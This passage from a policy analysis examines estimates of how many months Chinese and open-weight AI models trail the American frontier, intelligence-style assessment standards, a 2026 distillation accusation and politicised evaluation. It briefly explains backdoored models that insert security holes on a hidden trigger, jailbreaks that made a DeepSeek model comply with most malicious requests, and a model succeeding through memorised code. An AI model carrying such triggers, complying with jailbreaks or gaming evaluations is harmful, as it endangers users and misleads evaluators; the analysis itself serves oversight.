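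The weights are a matter of judgment. CAISI counts its five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the CTF-Archive-Diamond hacking challenges each make up a fifth of the result, as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. V4 did badly on both the puzzles and the hacking challenges. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but nothing in the data shows that abstract puzzles matter as much as mathematics, and V4 would be much closer to the frontier if science counted most.

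### From ability to a date

CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also drew one straight line through the best American models over time and another through the best Chinese ones. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead.

When progress follows a straight line, the conversion is simple:

lag in months = score gap ÷ points the leader gains per month

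The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. The 40-point margin of error on the gap therefore equals less than a month. The choice of tests and models gives more reason to doubt the eight-month estimate than the margin of error does.

Since the formula divides the score gap by the leader's speed, the gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader gains 30 points a month and the follower is eight months behind, a gap of 240 points. If the leader later gains 60 points a month and the follower is six months behind, the gap has grown to 360 points even though the lag has shrunk by two months.

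A lag also measures how much earlier an American model came out than the Chinese model that matched it, which is different from how long China will need to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) draws this distinction using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

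The difference matters more in cyber. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend. When GLM-5.2 came out two months later, Mythos Preview did not affect its measured cyber lag, because the model it matched was an older one, but GLM-5.2 was still far below the top. For this reason, UK AISI warned that its own estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump.

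### The published estimates

CAISI gave no figure in months for GLM-5.2. It matched the model with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in cyber, and the release dates imply lags of about six months overall and four in cyber. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines benchmark results into its own index, has estimated the lag several times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber-only version of that index in October. Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, measured offensive cyber skills on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

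| Source | Models that trail | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five domains | about 8 |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own data | DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | four domains | about 6 (from release dates) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 (from release dates) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 |
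| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | general index | 4 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | best Chinese models | general index | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | open models | offensive cyber | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI and CAISI stated no lag for Kimi K3, and their single-benchmark estimate of its ability had a wide margin of error.

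### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests causes the widest disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On its own suite, CAISI found V4 level with GPT-5. One of CAISI's charts exaggerates the contrast because it compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with only the CAISI tests on which V4 lags, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

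The same thing happened with Kimi K3 in July. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. Within a week, the British and American institutes had found K3 far behind the best American models at writing exploits.

The measured gap depends partly on whether the tests are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Private tests tend to be newer and harder, so difficulty may explain some of this difference. The analysis also warned that poor service from outside hosting companies may inflate the gap on private tests, but that problem doesn't apply to CAISI's tests.

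Memorised code can also distort the results. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this as well, so memorisation could make the estimated lag either too long or too short.

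Estimates also vary within a single field. UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, a lag of four months, and with Opus 4.5 on its long simulated network attack, a lag of almost seven months. The short tasks are the stronger evidence because there are more of them, and CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 using different tests. V4 did worse than the headline range suggests. On the simulated attack it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier itself, so V4's lag there must be longer than seven months.

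Three evaluations of GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, imply different lags. Irregular saw it make the kind of progress through multistage attacks that the firm had first seen in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Barry places it six to seven months behind. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Mythos Preview, which would make the lag five months at most. They wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its post argues that Z.ai released the model without adequate safeguards, an argument that a short lag supports. But the three also tested different things, and a model can lag by different amounts in building exploits and in planning long attacks.

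Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months are closer than they look. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise its estimate to six months. The lag also depends on which release it is measured from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5, the closest in score of the American models that set a record on the index, but five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, when the Americans pulled ahead. Epoch AI uses the second method. It also found an average score gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half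 months.

Epoch AI's averages put Chinese models seven months behind and open-weight models four months behind. These figures seem to conflict, since the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. The averages cover different periods, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Epoch AI found an open-weight lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Early in that period, the open-weight group included strong American models, such as Meta's Llama 2, that a Chinese average leaves out. A stricter matching rule for the Chinese figure could account for the rest. The distinction between open and Chinese models mattered less by spring 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through a hosted service, scored 149.1, below the open Kimi K2.6.

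Release dates can misstate the lag between laboratories, because laboratories use models internally before releasing them. Epoch AI also notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. If OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-5 three months before August 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 the day it was ready, the lag was eleven months, but it was eight if DeepSeek also held its model for three months. Partial releases make dating harder still. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so an analyst who matches a Chinese model with it has to decide whether to count from that limited release or from when the public could first use something equally good.

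Fitting a trend line makes the estimate less dependent on when individual models happened to be released, but it requires assumptions. In July CAISI fitted its lines to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, the point at which frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning, and kept only those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The shaded band around each line shows the range of plausible straight lines, but not whether progress was linear. Measuring a lead to Mythos Preview itself, rather than to the trend, makes it about seven months longer.

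Computing budgets can shift the dates by even more. Lyptus Research measured the length of task, in human working time, that each model could handle. The Decoder reports that this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when GPT-5.3 Codex got ten million tokens instead of two million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus found of one doubling every 5.7 months. A budget that suits one country's models slightly better could therefore create or remove a lag of several months.

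### Whether the gap is growing

The table's lags of eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2 come from different sets of tests, because CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 in between. The shorter lag therefore may not mean that China was catching up. Comparisons by a single organisation over time are better evidence, but they conflict. UK AISI found that open models' cyber capabilities lagged by 6–10 months for most of 2025 and by 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index grew from three months to four.

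The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's chart, on which the gap widens, with the Artificial Analysis index, on which it stays roughly constant. Both charts could be right, because whether a gap widens can depend on the scale. Suppose a leader improves from 90% to 99% on some set of tasks while a follower improves from 81% to 90%. The gap stays at nine percentage points, so an index that averages percentages would show no change. But the leader's odds of success grow from about 2 times the follower's to 11 times, which a scale built on odds, like CAISI's, would show as a gap widening from 130 points to over 400.

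In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware quoted Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. American companies had released new models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising on the same scale.

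### Whether one number is enough

Under the one-parameter model, the more capable AI has better odds of success on every task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 on CAISI's scale, which means about three times the odds on any given task, yet V4 scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science and mathematics. Most of those leads are one or two percentage points and could be chance. The largest, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME, looks more like a real difference in strengths. CAISI defends the one-parameter model as simple and good at prediction, but gives no figures in either of its reports for how well the model predicts.

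A lag can also stay constant while its practical meaning changes, because the trailing models become good enough for new kinds of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's revenue. Security has similar thresholds, and knowing that a model has crossed one is more useful to a browser maker than a lag in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

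The argument for reporting the gap in months is that policymakers need a summary, and they will use a careless one if testers don't supply a careful one. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead until Kimi K3 came out. The evidence that the lead was gone included a ranking in front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. A published method with tests fixed in advance is a better guide than the latest leaderboard. Months are also the natural unit for some decisions. UK AISI treats the cyber lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model without the safeguards.

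This is a good argument for having a summary, but it only weakly supports using a single summary for every ability. A defender who planned around GLM-5.2's overall lag of six months would expect to have two more months than if she had used its cyber lag. A separate lag for each field would be almost as easy to use, and CAISI already fits a separate scale for cyber.

### How to read a claim of lag

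On 27 November Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This was a forecast. It took a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and argued that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation would widen the gap. The article also cited Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This probably refers to Barry's estimate, and if so, the article misstates it in two ways. Barry measured only cyber capabilities, and he found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which does not show how far it trails any current model.

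A few questions catch most errors of this sort:

- Is the figure a measurement or a forecast, and which models had come out by then?
- Is it in months or in points? A gap of 3 percent and a lag of six months can describe the same two models.
- Which abilities does it cover? An overall lag may be too long or too short for cyber.
- Who chose the tests, did they choose before seeing the results, and could the developers have trained on the questions?
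- Does the trailing side consist of one model, all open-weight models or all Chinese models?
- Do the leading models include ones with restricted access, or ones still inside a laboratory?
- Did the analyst match the model with the record-setting rival closest in score, the first better one, a statistical tie or a trend line? For Kimi K2.6 this alone moves the answer from five months to eight.
- Did both sides get tools and a computing budget that let them show their best?
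- If the claim is that the gap has changed, did the same organisation use the same tests and the same matching rule both times?

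## Assessing what cannot be tested: unreleased models, computing power and secret sources

CAISI could put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier because it could download and run the model. It couldn't have tested a model that DeepSeek was still training, a system inside the Chinese military or a plan that Chinese leaders had not announced. Governments want to know about all three, so their analysts rely on indirect evidence.

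Foreign governments may be unable to test a model even after its developer has announced it. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until the release, no foreign government could run the model on its own servers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models, with options that included a ban on public releases. Under such a ban, CAISI could no longer download the best Chinese models.

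| What testers cannot run | Evidence analysts use instead | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | company statements, leaks, intercepted messages | how good the model is, and whether release is weeks or months away |
| Closed models offered only online | queries through the developer's service, the developer's own scores | whether the developer has a stronger version in-house |
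| Military systems | public tenders, procurement records, human sources | whether the system works and who uses it |
| Computing stock | chip shipments, company records, satellite images of data centres | the total, often by a factor of several, and what the chips are doing |
| Intentions | official documents, intercepts, human sources | what leaders will decide |

Better spying would not remove all of this uncertainty. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, wrote about Soviet plans in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He distinguished facts that analysts know poorly from things nobody can know yet because foreign leaders have not decided. The reported Chinese curbs may be of the second kind, since even a source in the room could only have told the Americans that officials were still discussing them.

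### Counting computing power

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run frontier models, and it is hard to hide a data centre. So analysts often start with computing power. The basic sum is:

operations used in training = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

A hypothetical laboratory has 40,000 to 80,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. It achieves 30% to 45% of that peak and trains for 60 to 120 days. The low figures give a total of about 6 × 10^25 operations and the high ones about 4 × 10^26. The total is uncertain by a factor of six, even though no input is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

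Published totals for the whole country vary even more. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, used data-centre records to project an overall Chinese capacity of more than 750 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second). The Chinese government's goal for AI computing in 2025 was 105 EFLOPS. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the two figures equal roughly 750,000 and 105,000 of these chips. If the sources counted 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast, the numbers of chips would be half as large.

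The projection is seven times the goal, but this doesn't measure how far China exceeded it, because the goal was for capacity in place by a certain date and the projection covers the whole build-out. A research institute close to the Chinese government counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, and developers don't finish every project they announce. Strider and SCSP also found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, its suppliers or organisations under American sanctions. Those ties justify a closer look at the 88 organisations, but they don't establish what any data centre computes.

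Chip counts can miss much of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Factories in Taiwan have historically made most of Huawei's Ascend chips, in violation of sanctions, according to Lawfare, an American site on national security law. An analyst who counted only chips made in China would have badly underestimated Huawei's supply. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which a count of chips inside China leaves out. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule against this remote access in November 2026.

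Even an exact count of chips wouldn't show how capable the models are, because a laboratory with better methods can do more with the same chips. An estimate of computing power can rule out an enormous training run, but it can't distinguish between a model that trails by three months and one that trails by eight. A developer's own statements may be more useful for that. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately three to six months", as Lawfare notes. The company had little commercial reason to exaggerate its lag, and its estimate is longer than the two months that CAISI derived from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

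Some American legislators want regular official estimates. An amendment filed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to report every year on China's advanced AI, including an assessment of chips by Huawei and other leading Chinese designers. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), an August bill, calls for a similar annual report.

### How American analysts write an assessment

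In intelligence work, an all-source assessment is an estimate that draws on both public and secret information. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring intelligence products to be objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned the law into rules for analysts. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually called ICD 203.

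The directive fixes the words analysts may use for probability. Kent had explained why this is necessary. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", and when he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Under ICD 203, analysts choose from one of two sets of seven terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
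|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |

Analysts state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one vague report about a secret laboratory might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because the next report could change her estimate a lot. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so she might write: "The laboratory has likely trained a model better than any it has released.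 We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." However, the directive doesn't define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently.

Analysts must also describe how good their sources are and separate information from assumptions. ODNI's *ICD 203* directs them to explain the causes of uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge, and to name developments that would change that uncertainty. If two agencies disagree significantly, analysts must tell the reader. In a joint estimate, the dissenting agency usually states its view in the text or a footnote.

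These rules make an assessment clearer, but not necessarily correct. One outcome cannot show that a "likely" judgment was wrong, because events with a 70% probability fail to happen 30% of the time. Checking an agency's reliability requires comparing many such judgments with what happened, and the public rarely sees enough of them.

### What CAISI means by "probably"

CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so ICD 203 does not bind it, but its GLM-5.2 report uses similar language. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in coding and cyber. Under ICD 203, "probably" means a 55–80% chance, but CAISI gave no range for its judgments.

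We can estimate a rough probability for particular tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% with a standard error of 2.0 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.6% with a standard error of 2.8. The difference is 1.7 points, with a standard error of √(2.0² + 2.8²), or 3.4. If neither model was favoured beforehand, the chance that GLM-5.2 is truly better at these tasks is about 69%, which fits "probably". On PortBench, where V4 Pro scored two points higher, the same calculation gives GLM-5.2 only a 38% chance of being better. CAISI also counted cyber tasks as coding, and GLM-5.2 led by seven points on CTF-Archive, so "probably" is reasonable for coding as a whole. But these figures cover only one rival and account only for random error in the scores. By saying "probably", CAISI was presumably also allowing for open-weight models it didn't run.

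Its wording was less consistent on the hijacking of software agents. In the summary, GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI evaluated. In the body, it is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, without the restriction to Chinese models or to those CAISI evaluated. An intelligence reviewer would return this for revision because ICD 203 calls for consistent terms.

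In other respects the report would do well under ICD 203. CAISI lists its sources, presents Z.ai's claims beside its own results and comments on the differences. It also warns that its safeguard tests give a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what an attacker can get through prompts. Readers who dislike the word "probably" can look at the scores instead, but when the source is secret they may have only that word to go on.

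### The distillation accusation of September 2026

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that six Chinese firms copied American models, likely with their government's awareness. CISA is the American civilian agency for cyber defence. The cybersecurity advisory is meant to help companies defend themselves. Some of its claims are much easier to establish than others.

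The claims about traffic are the easiest to check. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the firms had drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, shared premium subscriptions among teams and switched routes automatically when an American company cut one off. MiniMax is said to have used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its own software work and to have given it instructions meant to make it operate as if it were a MiniMax product. American companies could have seen most of this activity in their own records, but linking a disguised account to a particular firm takes further evidence.

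The agencies had to infer what the firms did with the data and how much it helped. They call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is hard to judge from the word "billions". DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so even 10 billion tokens of American output would be less than 0.1% of that. Even a small share could matter, because developers use distilled data mainly in the last stages of training, where a small set of good examples can change a model a great deal. But showing that distillation was the core would require comparing the finished models with versions trained without the American data, which only the Chinese developers could do.

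Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. None of these could have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions in the V3 series, which DeepSeek kept updating through 2025, and been careless about the dates. The mistake doesn't refute the accusation, but a Chinese expert would notice it at once.

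The claim about the Chinese government has the least visible support. It appears in the advisory's summary ("Likely with Chinese government awareness") and, in slightly different words, where the agencies attribute the campaigns. They give no reason or level of confidence in either place. They may have an intercepted message or a human source, or they may have reasoned that the Chinese state watches its leading AI firms closely and could hardly have missed activity on this scale. If "likely" has its ICD 203 meaning, they put the probability at 55–80%, but an advisory issued partly by a non-intelligence agency may not follow that directive.

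"Awareness" is also a weak word. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation earlier in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the White House made a similar accusation in April. By September, Chinese officials must at least have known of the allegations. The claim would be much more serious if it meant that they had known of the campaigns from the start or had encouraged them, but the agencies don't specify whether it means either.

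China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day, calling the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. In the National Law Review's summary, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry defends the practice at length but doesn't address the proxy services or shared accounts. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the conduct was wrong. The US complaint depends on American companies' terms of use and Chinese firms' efforts to evade blocks. The ministry's comparison would be stronger if American developers had obtained Chinese outputs in the same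 way.

The claims about traffic are probably right in outline. They are specific and agree with what the American companies had said before. But that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agencies may have relied on the same companies' records, and the companies would benefit commercially from action against cheaper rivals.

### The House report and risks that tests may miss

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had asked for documents and briefings from three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni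 Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The committees' fifth finding is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a column for Lawfare, Uren (2026) called this part of the report "a bit handwavy". He wrote that some risks may be hard to detect, but that this is presumably true of any AI system, wherever its developers are. He was reassured that the companies already take precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the model's files against cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints).

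Uren is right about the wording. "Can" and "may" are compatible with any probability above zero, and neither is among ICD 203's terms for likelihood. No test could prove the finding wrong, because a hidden flaw would also produce a clean result.

There is still a good case for the claim. A developer could train a model to insert a security hole in its code only when a request contains a certain phrase. If the trigger is one of a billion equally plausible phrases, a tester who tries a million of them has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. DoorDash's hashes wouldn't help, since they show only that nobody has altered the file since its publication. A model can also change after the test. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model by retraining Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an evaluation of K2.5 is weak evidence about Composer 2. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone can strip the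 safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Retraining and the removal of safeguards are problems with open-weight models from any country, as Uren would say. Hidden triggers are the strongest reason to treat Chinese models differently, but American developers could plant them too. To conclude that Chinese developers are more likely to, a reader needs evidence that the Chinese government wants triggers planted and can make companies do it. The classified annex may contain such evidence, but the public can't tell from the annex's existence. The committees could have made the finding much stronger by naming one model, one behaviour and one standard test that had missed it.

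Other claims in the report rest on public sources that readers can check. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cyber capabilities. Their main evidence is Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and its estimate of the gap is the shortest of several conflicting ones. The chairmen also describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are serious, but the model was doing what its user asked, and ordinary capability tests can detect the ability to do that.

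The committees drew on the September advisory for their account of distillation, so their report does not independently confirm it. A 2025 report by the China committee had already called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, as quoted in HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. In 2026, the three agencies made the accusation without that qualification. They may have had better evidence by then, or they may have written less carefully.

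CNAS (2026) recommended in June that the Energy Department set up a classified programme to attack and probe advanced Chinese systems. Testers could use intelligence to decide where to look for hidden behaviour. That would answer Uren's objection inside the government, but the public would still see only the conclusions.

### Publishing the evidence or asking for trust

An agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source. If the NSA quoted an intercepted message about distillation, the sender would know to stop using that channel. A human source who was exposed could be imprisoned or killed. Publishing details of how American companies recognise disguised accounts would help the people who disguise them. These are good reasons for secrecy whether the evidence is strong or weak, so an outsider can't judge its quality from the fact that it is secret.

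Withholding evidence weakens the finding. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns, and would move to 70% if she were sure that the word "likely" reflected secret evidence. If she thinks it just as probable that the agencies added the word without such evidence, she should move only to about 60%.

Chinese officials could learn little about their own conduct from American evidence, but a lot about how the Americans found out. This makes full publication least attractive when dealing with the government that the agencies are accusing. The evidence would be more useful to allies and the American public, who don't know the truth, but the agencies can't publish it for them without also showing it to Beijing.

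Agencies can release part of their evidence. *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* (New Kerala, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House said only that the government "has information indicating" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. The September advisory named six firms, dozens of American models and the skills the firms had sought, so Anthropic, for instance, can compare the claims about Claude with its own logs. The added detail made the accusation more credible to people who could check it, but also exposed the mistake about the dates.

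Public evidence can sometimes replace secret evidence. If an agency learns of a data centre from a spy, it can look for the building in commercial satellite images and publish those. It can also wait until a developer releases a model and then cite test results. Public evidence of what officials knew or intended is rarely available, so a government that makes claims about either usually has to choose between exposing its source and asking others to believe it without proof.

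## How political pressure enters an assessment, and how to detect it

An assessment is politicised when the conclusions policymakers want shape its content or its release. This can happen even if the testers work honestly and nobody changes a number, because an official can choose the question, the comparison or the publication date. An outsider can look for signs of this at each stage, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

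| Stage | Possible sign of pressure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Testers study only what would embarrass a rival | Officials need that answer for a real decision |
| Comparison | The rival faces whichever opponent makes it look worst | Only one opponent is comparable |
| Summary | The headline is stronger than the results | A short text has to leave things out |
| Timing | Unwelcome findings take longer to appear | Harder tests take longer |
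| Publication | Only welcome findings appear | The details would help attackers |
| Appointments | Directors leave after unwelcome findings | They leave for other reasons |
| Supervision | The testers answer to officials who want a certain result | Decision-makers need quick advice |

### The question and the comparison

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". The White House had therefore chosen the subject before CAISI tested anything, and left open whether the results would be published. The senior Democrat on the House committee on China quotes the passage in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Khanna, 2026).

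Evaluators can still honestly answer a question that was chosen for political reasons. NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, which is useful to a business choosing a chatbot. But testers who look only for one government's narratives will not notice a model that favours another's, so the result doesn't show whether American models lean towards American official positions.

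CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not Chinese Communist Party narratives. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on those narratives and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He opposes the administration, so people in both parties want CAISI to examine this.

The choice of comparison model strongly affected CAISI's finding on cost. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged in cost as well as performance. The cost claim was based on one American model, which NIST didn't name in the announcement. That model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

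CAISI explained how it chose an American model to compare with V4 Pro on cost. It removed every model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could use, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This was a hard test for the Chinese model because CAISI had excluded the expensive American ones. The finding also conflicted with what the Commerce Department had announced about DeepSeek the year before.

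CAISI could have made either model look cheaper through its choice of tasks. V4 Pro's list price is $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while GPT-5.4 mini's is $0.75 and $4.50. If both models use the same number of tokens, a short question with a long answer (1,000 tokens in, 10,000 out) costs 3.7 cents with V4 Pro and 4.6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A long document with a short answer (100,000 in, 1,000 out) costs 17.7 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI measured actual costs across its existing benchmarks and gave technical reasons for leaving out two of the nine, so it had little room to pick tasks that would produce a particular result.

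### The headline

Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was a fair summary of the software engineering and cyber results, but on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro the gap was about one percentage point. Blunt language was also fair for some of the security results. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

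Lutnick said the results showed why relying on "foreign AI" is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about French or Korean models. His statement was a sales argument for American AI, and it appeared in the same NIST announcement as the measurements.

The later reports are plainer. CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking lagged behind the leading American models but that its release was a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector. The V4 Pro report contains no statement from Lutnick, and its key findings include that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and was more cost-efficient than similar models. The Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI led with K3's large deficit, but added that completing their simulated network attack was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

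The sober wording makes the 2026 reports easier to trust, because readers no longer have to separate the testers' conclusions from the Secretary's. But it is weaker evidence of how carefully the tests were done. The 2025 measurements may have been just as careful, and an official could influence a result even if the report is dryly worded.

### Whether and when a report appears

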